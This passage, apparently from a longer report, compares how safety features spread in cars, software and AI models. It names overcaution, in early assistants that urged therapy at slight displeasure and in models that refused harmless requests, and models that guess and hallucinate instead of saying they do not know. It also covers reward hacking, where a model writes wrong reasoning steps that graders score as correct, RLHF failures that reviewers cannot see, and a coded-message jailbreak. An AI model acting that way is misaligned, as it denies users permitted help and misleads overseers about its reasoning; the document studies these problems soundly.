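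Insurers challenged the cancellation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the department had acted arbitrarily because, if it expected people to unhook the belts, it should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court described the industry's earlier resistance as "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transport secretary, issued a rule requiring passive restraints in 10% of 1987 models, rising to all new cars from September 1989. She promised to cancel it if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989, which led carmakers to campaign for such laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met her conditions, so the requirement stayed.

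In 1988, when carmakers could still comply with automatic belts alone, Chrysler announced that it would make driver airbags standard in its American-built cars, although its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had long opposed them. It then advertised the airbags as a reason to buy, and competitors followed. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by September 1997. Most new cars had them well before then.

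Demand had led carmakers to install airbags before the mandate required them, but the 1984 rule had probably helped. It required every car to have some kind of passive restraint, so a maker that left out the airbag had to install an automatic belt, which many drivers disliked. If an airbag costs $400 and the belt $150, for example, the maker has to recover only the $250 difference from buyers who prefer the airbag.

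The same rule protected makers that had waited. Alexis Geier sued Honda after a crash in a 1987 Accord that had no driver airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked the suit by five votes to four, because the 1984 rule had deliberately allowed a gradual phase-in and a mixture of devices. State courts could not penalise a maker for a choice the federal rule left open. A weak or gradual rule can therefore reduce the pressure to adopt if it blocks lawsuits that would have pushed firms further.

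The federal crash test also led makers to design powerful airbags, because they had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. Between 1990 and 2008, inflating airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Regulators allowed less powerful airbags from 1997.

Airbags still save far more people than they kill. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that they reduce driver deaths in frontal crashes by 29%. But in 1977 the department forecast that passive restraints would save about 12,000 lives a year, and the regulator estimated that frontal airbags saved only about 2,800 in 2017. Part of the difference is that most people now wear seat belts, which already prevent some of the deaths that airbags would have prevented.

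### Stability control and emergency braking

Electronic stability control (ESC) also helps the driver before a crash. Sensors compare where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to turn it back and may cut engine power. The car handles better on a wet or icy bend, so ESC is a dominant improvement for ordinary driving, although some people switch it off on a racetrack.

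Electronic stability control (ESC) went on sale in 1995. In April 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator, required it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2011. NHTSA estimated that ESC prevented 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in SUVs. ESC was already on 29% of 2006 models, and makers planned to reach 71% by 2011. In the final year of the phase-in, the rule therefore added ESC to the remaining 29% or so of new vehicles.

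Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make it standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022, and all of them eventually did. The dispute is now about how well the braking must work. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires systems that also detect pedestrians and warn the driver of a collision ahead. The May 2024 version required cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour.

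The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) reported that this litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when or in what form the rule would take effect. The original deadline was September 2029. Some carmakers may reasonably put off redesigning their systems until they know what the final test will be.

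| | Airbags | Stability control | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1973 | 1995 | 2003 |
| Requirement for all new cars issued | 1991 | 2007 | 2024 |
| Years between the two | 18 | 12 | 21 |
| Deadline for all new cars | 1997 | 2011 | 2029, in doubt |
| Estimated effect | 29% fewer driver deaths in frontal crashes | about half as many fatal single-vehicle crashes | about half as many rear-end crashes |

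The dates are weak evidence that better handling made ESC spread faster, because other advantages may also have helped. ESC was cheap to add because it reused sensors and valves from anti-lock brakes, which many cars already had. Drivers may not notice it until they skid, and it never stops a car from starting. Even after a mandate, older cars take a long time to disappear. If owners replace a fifteenth of all cars each year, starting with the oldest, a feature that is standard on every new car still takes 15 years to reach every car on the road.

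### Software makers and their licences

Software makers have faced much less legal pressure than carmakers. They usually license a program "as is", disclaim responsibility for losses and limit any damages to the price the customer paid. American courts often enforce such terms between businesses and generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. This may change as courts decide the lawsuits now pending against AI developers.

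The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it much easier for consumers to claim compensation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and that it covers products placed on the market after December 8. In June, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

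LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) explains that software, including AI, now counts as a product, and that an injured person does not have to prove the maker was at fault. The person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* reports that victims now gain access to evidence, and that courts can sometimes presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the maker proves otherwise. Makers cannot use a licence to exclude this liability, and they can be liable for failing to supply necessary security updates.

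Industry custom gives makers little protection. A maker can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. But in 1997 the EU's highest court ruled that the same defence in the old directive referred to the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever was usual in the industry. A maker could hardly use this defence for a SQL injection flaw, since programmers have known about SQL injection for more than twenty years.

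The directive also reduces the risk that the saw makers feared. A court may not find a product defective solely because a better product, or an improved version of the same product, is available. A software maker can therefore release a safer version without automatically making the old one legally defective, though a victim may still use the new version as evidence of what was possible.

The directive does not cover many losses from insecure software. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. A person cannot claim for a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss alone, and businesses cannot claim for their own losses. In the earlier example, securing a program cost the maker 10 per copy and prevented losses of 30, most of them from stolen customer data. If the directive made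 the maker pay for only 3 of the 30, leaving the program insecure would still be cheaper.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act directly regulates the security of most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Makers will then have to ship products without known exploitable flaws, set them up securely by default, and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

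Unlike the American train-brake mandate, the Act lets makers choose how to comply. They can use Rust, safer C++ or better testing, so the Act does not create a patent problem like SawStop's. But makers of most ordinary products can assess their own compliance, so some could adopt safety measures in name only.

The Act could also delay some redesigns of older software. Only its reporting duty applies to products placed on the market before December 11, 2027, unless the maker substantially modifies them. Routine security fixes generally do not count as substantial modifications, but a major redesign might. A maker that wants to avoid the new duties therefore has a reason to keep patching an old product instead of redesigning it.

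## AI safety methods that improved performance and were adopted

AI developers quickly adopted training on people's preferences for their language models, though no law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic published their main results in March and April 2022, and within a year ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant all relied on this kind of training. The training made the models safer in some respects, and users greatly preferred them.

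AI researchers discuss such methods in terms of the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines this cost relative to an unaligned system and treats zero as the best case. Others think the tax can be negative, which would make the safer system the better product.

### Performance, development and delay

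In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's early work on human feedback, describes three downsides of aligning a model. A performance tax is any ability the model loses through alignment. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time alignment adds before the model is ready for customers.

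In the adopter's condition, the performance tax reduces B, the development tax is part of K, and the delay adds to T. A method can therefore improve performance, which is a negative performance tax, and still lose money. Leike roughly estimates that aligning GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, cost 5–20% as much as developing it, and he says it took about nine months. Later models took only about three months because the team could reuse much of its data and code.

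Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one at the rest, it uses 1.3 times as much computing, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but that counts all four attempts as extra.)

He thinks even a 10% loss of performance from making a model safer could be too much in a competitive market, since customers who use a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was less widely adopted than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Its stricter safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, but the products differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not be the reason.

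EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two responses to the tax. One is to persuade or help developers to accept the tax, and the other is to reduce it. If a safety method improves performance, developers may need much less persuading to adopt it.

### Training on human preferences

A base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, is awkward to use. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. That was a plausible continuation, since a web page with one writing exercise often has others.

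Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request.

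The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. They fitted the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%, and when one leads by two points, the probability that it is preferred is 88%. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new requests, the reward model scored them, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors.

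OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when the request to GPT-3 included examples of good answers. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had not supplied any training data had similar preferences.

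InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on some measures of safety. In tasks such as summarising a document, it made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Because it followed instructions better, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but far more when asked for toxic text. Without either instruction, it was no less toxic than GPT-3.

The training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on two tests of reading comprehension, one of common sense and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. This raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores remained lower.

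The final training runs took about 1.8% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. That figure excludes staff and contractors, which helps explain why Leike's estimate of the full cost is higher. Later methods were simpler. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports a test judged by GPT-4 in which DPO's win rate was about 61%, compared with 57% for PPO.

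### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) found that modest alignment measures did not reduce the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), from the same group at Anthropic, reports the effects of RLHF on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The smaller models did worse after RLHF on a wide range of standard tests. Except on a trivia test, the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better after RLHF when the test gave no worked examples, and about equally well when it did.

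RLHF also improved the programming ability of models that had already trained on computer code. Bai and colleagues think larger models may lose less of their existing ability during further training. But the researchers collected their human feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. Either way, a researcher who tested only small models would have concluded that alignment reduces performance.

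Customers could also see the benefit easily. A company using GPT-3 could send the same request to InstructGPT and compare the answers within a minute, whereas a buyer of accounting software cannot compare two products by flaws that nobody has found yet. RLHF's benefit did not depend on other developers adopting it, so it avoided the coordination problem that railway couplers had.

### The dispute over a negative alignment tax

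People who speak of a negative alignment tax often cite RLHF, pointing out that GPT-4 is both more useful and better behaved than its base model, and that leading developers adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete. They also cite process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning. They think safety researchers should look for more methods that a developer would want even if it cared only about profit.

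Critics reply that the base model is the wrong comparison, because a developer could use the same training to make a model that is helpful and nothing else. Suppose users rate three models out of 100:

| Model | Usefulness |
|---|---|
| Base model | 30 |
| Trained only to be helpful | 80 |
| Trained to be helpful and harmless | 76 |

The harmless assistant scores 46 points higher than the base model but 4 points lower than the helpful-only model, and that 4-point drop is the performance lost by making it harmless. Both sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether making the assistant harmless improved its performance, because the answer depends on which model it is compared with.

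InstructGPT cannot settle the question because OpenAI did not train it for harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues note. Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless, and trained others only to be helpful for comparison. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The models trained for both goals were still very helpful, but Bai and colleagues found that the goals often conflicted. A reward model trained to judge only one did much worse than chance at judging the other.

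Some of Bai and colleagues' early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is easier to learn than giving a good answer. The feedback made this worse because workers testing for harm had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to respond well. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports a milder version of the problem at OpenAI, where including more safety-related requests in training made models safer but also slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones.

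RLHF did make models more useful, mostly because it trained them to be helpful. Training them to be harmless seems to have made them slightly less useful, an effect that developers reduced but did not clearly eliminate. Competition can explain why developers adopted RLHF, but it does not by itself explain why they also trained models to refuse some customers' requests. They probably did that for other reasons, such as their reputation, fear of regulation and concern about harm.

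Another objection is that RLHF may hide failures. It teaches a model to avoid behaviour that reviewers recognise as bad, and developers often rely on similar reviewers to check the result. Suppose a model has 100 harmful habits, reviewers can recognise 80 of them, and training removes 90% of those 80. The reviewers see the number fall from 80 to 8. The true number has fallen from 100 to 28, including 20 habits that the reviewers can't recognise. The model is safer, but people may trust it more than they should. A developer that released a more powerful model because of such a test could cause more harm.

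Defenders of RLHF answer that visible failures matter too, since a model without this training might explain how to build a weapon to anyone who asked. Part of the disagreement is about what alignment means. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of AI alignment and argues that a measure can advance one while hindering another. RLHF could easily be such a measure, if it makes today's assistants behave better while making deeper faults harder to find.

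### Reasoning over a written policy

With ordinary RLHF, a model has to infer the developer's rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches it the text of the rules and trains it to think about them before answering. The process described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts with a reasoning model, which is a model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. At the start, this model has been trained only to be helpful.

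OpenAI gives this model a request and the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model filters out the bad examples. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward model that can read the policy scores the answers. People do not have to write or label any of the answers, which lowers the development tax.

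In one example, a user sends a coded message asking how to take payments the police cannot trace, and tells the model to reply without revealing the decoded text. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, identifies the trick and the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI compared o1, its first model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One test used jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training, and another used harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models often improve on one of these tests by getting worse on the other, but o1 achieved a better combination of results than the other models.

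OpenAI's published comparison is good evidence that o1 was a better-behaved product, but weaker evidence about the effect of deliberative alignment. The four models differed in size, training data and general ability, and o1 could reason at length before answering. A cleaner test would compare o1 with the helpful-only model it started from, on ordinary tasks as well as safety. Without that test, the comparison cannot show that deliberative alignment improved performance, which would be a negative performance tax. Reasoning about the policy also uses some compute, which is a small tax by Leike's measure.

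A model's safety probably depends more on what its developer trained it to reason about than on whether it reasons. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers, tested 32 models with openly available parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them OpenAI's. The study attributes this to the models' ability to reason and reflect. But Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model that can answer with or without a chain of thought, is less safe when it uses one. Its safety score on a test of requests involving deception falls from 0.90 to 0.71.

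In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the method for everyday safety but says it would frighten him as a developer's main strategy. The model helps generate and judge its own training examples, so mistakes in its initial values could become entrenched. People check the finished model but can catch only the failures they recognise. He thinks the method helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes but could make a badly intentioned one better at doing the wrong thing. He also notes that the jailbreaks OpenAI tested were designed for models that did not reason this way.

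OpenAI went on using the method. It trained o3 with it, and then built the safety training of GPT-5 on top of it.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Deliberative alignment still taught o1 and o3 to choose between complying and refusing, largely according to what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows how this can fail. In its example, o3 gave full technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request for the same information was blunter.

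Safe completions make the reward depend on what the answer contains. One reward model scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and the total reward is

r = h × s

A model can earn a high helpfulness score by doing the task or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering useful alternatives. The multiplication matters, as some made-up scores for a risky request show:

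| Answer | h | s | h × s | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General explanation without the dangerous steps | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so dangerous instructions get no reward and a bare refusal gets very little. The model therefore does best by finding something useful it can safely say. Averaging the scores would give dangerous instructions almost as much reward as a bare refusal.

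Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The only intended difference was that one version learned refusals and the other learned safe completions. The safe-completion version gave safer answers when the user's purpose was unclear, and about equally safe answers when it was plainly harmless or plainly malicious. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 on malicious ones, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

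Outside reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer:

| | Controlled experiment: refusals | Controlled experiment: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. In the controlled experiment, safe completions cut by a third the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

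The automatic helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than the outside reviewers' judgments, which did not depend on OpenAI's rules. On malicious requests the scores rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but the scale gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so a model trained to explain its refusals was bound to gain. The scores also left out unsafe answers, so they did not cover exactly the same answers for each model. OpenAI had also revised its policy to allow general information about topics it had previously refused to discuss, which may account for some of the extra helpfulness.

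The controlled experiment showed that safe completions were a dominant improvement over refusals, which OpenAI was replacing. It didn't show that safety training leaves a model equally useful to every user, because both versions had safety training and neither was compared with a helpful-only model. A user who wants the dangerous details would still get more from a model without it. Switching took fairly little work, because most of the change was in the reward and the rest of the deliberative alignment process could stay. OpenAI published the method in August 2025 and had already used it in GPT-5.

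Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document on the model's testing and safeguards, which reports that training favoured answers that both followed policy and were more helpful. The reward is different but serves much the same purpose. In August 2026, *ALTSTEER*, a paper on steering models towards constructive refusals, described a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives.

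### Reasoning lost in safety training

Some experiments do compare a model directly with itself before safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning in this way. If J₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J − J₀

and there is a tax whenever Δ is below zero.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training caused a large drop in a model's performance. They trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One set of examples, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought, and the other, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

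| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model performing worse than before it learned to reason, perhaps because the model had learned to stop thinking early, whatever the question. SafeChain lowered performance less but left many harmful answers. When SafeChain was applied to another model, LIMO, harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%, and the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 49.5 to 41.4.

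A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost much less, about one point on the same science test. Another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, so they probably resembled the way this model already reasoned. But this model's share of harmful answers also fell by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested whether reinforcement learning could avoid the loss. Supervised training makes a model copy set answers, whereas reinforcement learning lets it write its own and rewards the good ones. They compared the two on smaller models from DeepSeek and Qwen, with four tests of mathematics and science. Averaging those four tests gives:

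| Training | DeepSeek 7B: reasoning | DeepSeek 7B: risky requests refused | Qwen3 8B: reasoning | Qwen3 8B: risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.5 | 26% | 67.7 | 40% |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 52.7 | 25% | 64.7 | 29% |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 54.5 | 59% | 68.1 | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 requests | 55.9 | 66% | 68.5 | 58% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best results on both measures. Jia and colleagues think it preserves a model's tendency to explore. They measured how uncertain the model was about what to write next at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it may change direction. After reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek model was much less uncertain on harmful requests but almost as uncertain as before on hard mathematics. Supervised training had reduced its uncertainty more on the mathematics, where exploring several approaches is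 useful.

However, the choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as the type of training. Supervised training on STAR-1, a small set of carefully selected examples, did not lower either model's average reasoning score. The gains from reinforcement learning were small, at 1.4 points for DeepSeek and 0.8 for Qwen, and Qwen's science score fell slightly. The largest gain, Qwen's 3.5 points on a 30-question mathematics competition, amounts to about one more correct answer.

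Under the stricter comparison, these results come closest to showing a performance gain from safety training. They support the claim that safety training need not reduce reasoning ability, but provide only weak evidence that it improves reasoning. Jia and colleagues did not test models above 8 billion parameters or use jailbreaks tailored to their own models. Their safety tests also did not check whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests, where a helpful-only model would have the clearest advantage.

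Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the remedies it reviewed still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two main approaches: improving the training examples, and changing the training itself, for instance by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) combines both by selecting examples of moderate difficulty and then using reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check.

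## AI safety methods that promised both and stalled

In 2023 OpenAI researchers reported that process supervision was both safer than the usual method and better at mathematics. It did not catch on as its inventors hoped, partly because rewards that a computer can check are cheap and have worked well. DeepSeek tried process supervision while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but left it out.

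### Grading every step

Outcome supervision grades only a model's final answer, whereas process supervision grades each step that leads to it. For example, a model asked to work out 3 × (4 + 5) might write "4 + 5 = 8" and then "3 × 8 = 27". Both steps are wrong but the answer is right, so outcome supervision gives full marks. Process supervision flags the first step as a mistake.

A model that learns only from outcomes can pick up reasoning that nobody would approve of, as long as that reasoning usually leads to the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) call process supervision inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

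To measure how feedback on each step affects performance, researchers had people read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step is correct, and multiplied these chances to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of the ten drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

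For each test problem, the GPT-4 model wrote many solutions and the reward model picked one. The process-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. The researchers also used recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, and compared three ways of picking from 100 solutions:

| Exam | Problems | Most common answer | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
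|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model got about 21 more problems right than the outcome reward model. The two had been trained on different sets of solutions, which could have explained the gap, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better, whatever the amount of data.

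Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, and thought this could lead more developers to adopt it. They did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. They also used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and skipped the step that matters most to a developer, which is using it to train the model that writes them. They measured the gain in performance, but argued for the gain in safety from how the method works, without testing whether it made a model behave better.

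### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a version called R1-Zero, using a reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

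Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, each correct answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model therefore learns which lines of reasoning tend to work without anyone labelling the individual steps. During training, R1-Zero's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

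DeepSeek gave three reasons for rejecting process rewards. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Whether a step is correct is also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a model under heavy training learns to score well on a reward model without reasoning any better, which is called reward hacking. The developer then has to retrain the reward model, which takes computing power and complicates training.

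DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, which agrees with the 2023 result. But it judged that in large-scale reinforcement learning the gain was too small to justify the extra computing. It gave no figures for that judgement, and it cautioned that its failure did not prove the method unworkable.

Reward hacking threatens the safety gain as well as the performance gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model can learn to write incorrect steps that the reward model scores as correct. People who read those steps to check on the model would then see reasoning written to score well, which could be worse than reasoning that had never been graded.

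DeepSeek did evaluate some aspects of R1's reasoning. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. It also trained a safety reward model that judged R1's whole response, including the chain of thought. A developer may thus accept a small alignment tax for a benefit its users can see, while rejecting a method that researchers had advertised as having no alignment tax.

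### Cheaper step labels

Research on process rewards continued after R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes PRIME, a method that needs no step labels and updates its reward model during training. This addresses DeepSeek's objections about labelling and retraining.

Other researchers generate the labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains the usual technique, in which a model completes a solution many times from a given step and the researchers count how often it reaches the right answer. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed from the third step but only 1 of 10 from the fourth, the fourth step is probably a mistake.

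Labeling reasoning steps by whether they tend to lead to the right answer is much cheaper than paying mathematicians to label them, but it gives up part of the original argument for safety. A step can now get a good label even if a person would not endorse it.

It is unclear how much developers use process rewards in their products. OpenAI's documentation for o1 does not disclose whether the company trained the model this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes DeepSeek's choice mainly to computers' ability to check answers in mathematics and programming, and suggests that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing. Process supervision may therefore have more to offer in subjective work, but DeepSeek's first objection is also strongest there, because nobody has a clear definition of a correct step in a short story.

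### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

Outcome rewards also affect how a model responds when it lacks the information to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

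Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing when they don't know the answer because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. This holds even for guessing a birthday, where the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

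Now suppose each wrong answer costs L points. Guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post on the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of this table apply different penalties to its figures:

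| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined to answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores 2 points higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. Most people who wanted facts would surely prefer the newer model, so for them the benchmark ranks the two in the wrong order.

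Training can teach a model to guess rather than admit it doesn't know. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the group comparison method DeepSeek used, when applied to a standard set of school mathematics problems, gives no reward to a response without the correct answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times, guessing 15 times and declining to answer once, and one guess is right by luck. The lucky guess scores +3.87, while the honest refusal and the wrong guesses each score −0.26.

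A developer can add a penalty for wrong answers to its own training, but this requires care. Suppose a model early in training gets 30% of answers right, and each correct answer earns 1 point while each error loses 1. Answering then earns −0.4 points on average, while declining earns 0. The model may learn to decline everything and so never learn to solve the harder problems.

### Who controls the scoreboard

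Any developer can train its own model to admit ignorance, and OpenAI evidently released one that declined to answer half of SimpleQA's questions, but a developer cannot change how everyone else scores its model. Suppose a more cautious model would gain a developer 10 units of revenue from customers who value reliability but lose it 15 from customers who choose by leaderboard position. The developer would be better off with the model that guesses. If the leaderboards penalised errors, the cautious model might attract both kinds of customer.

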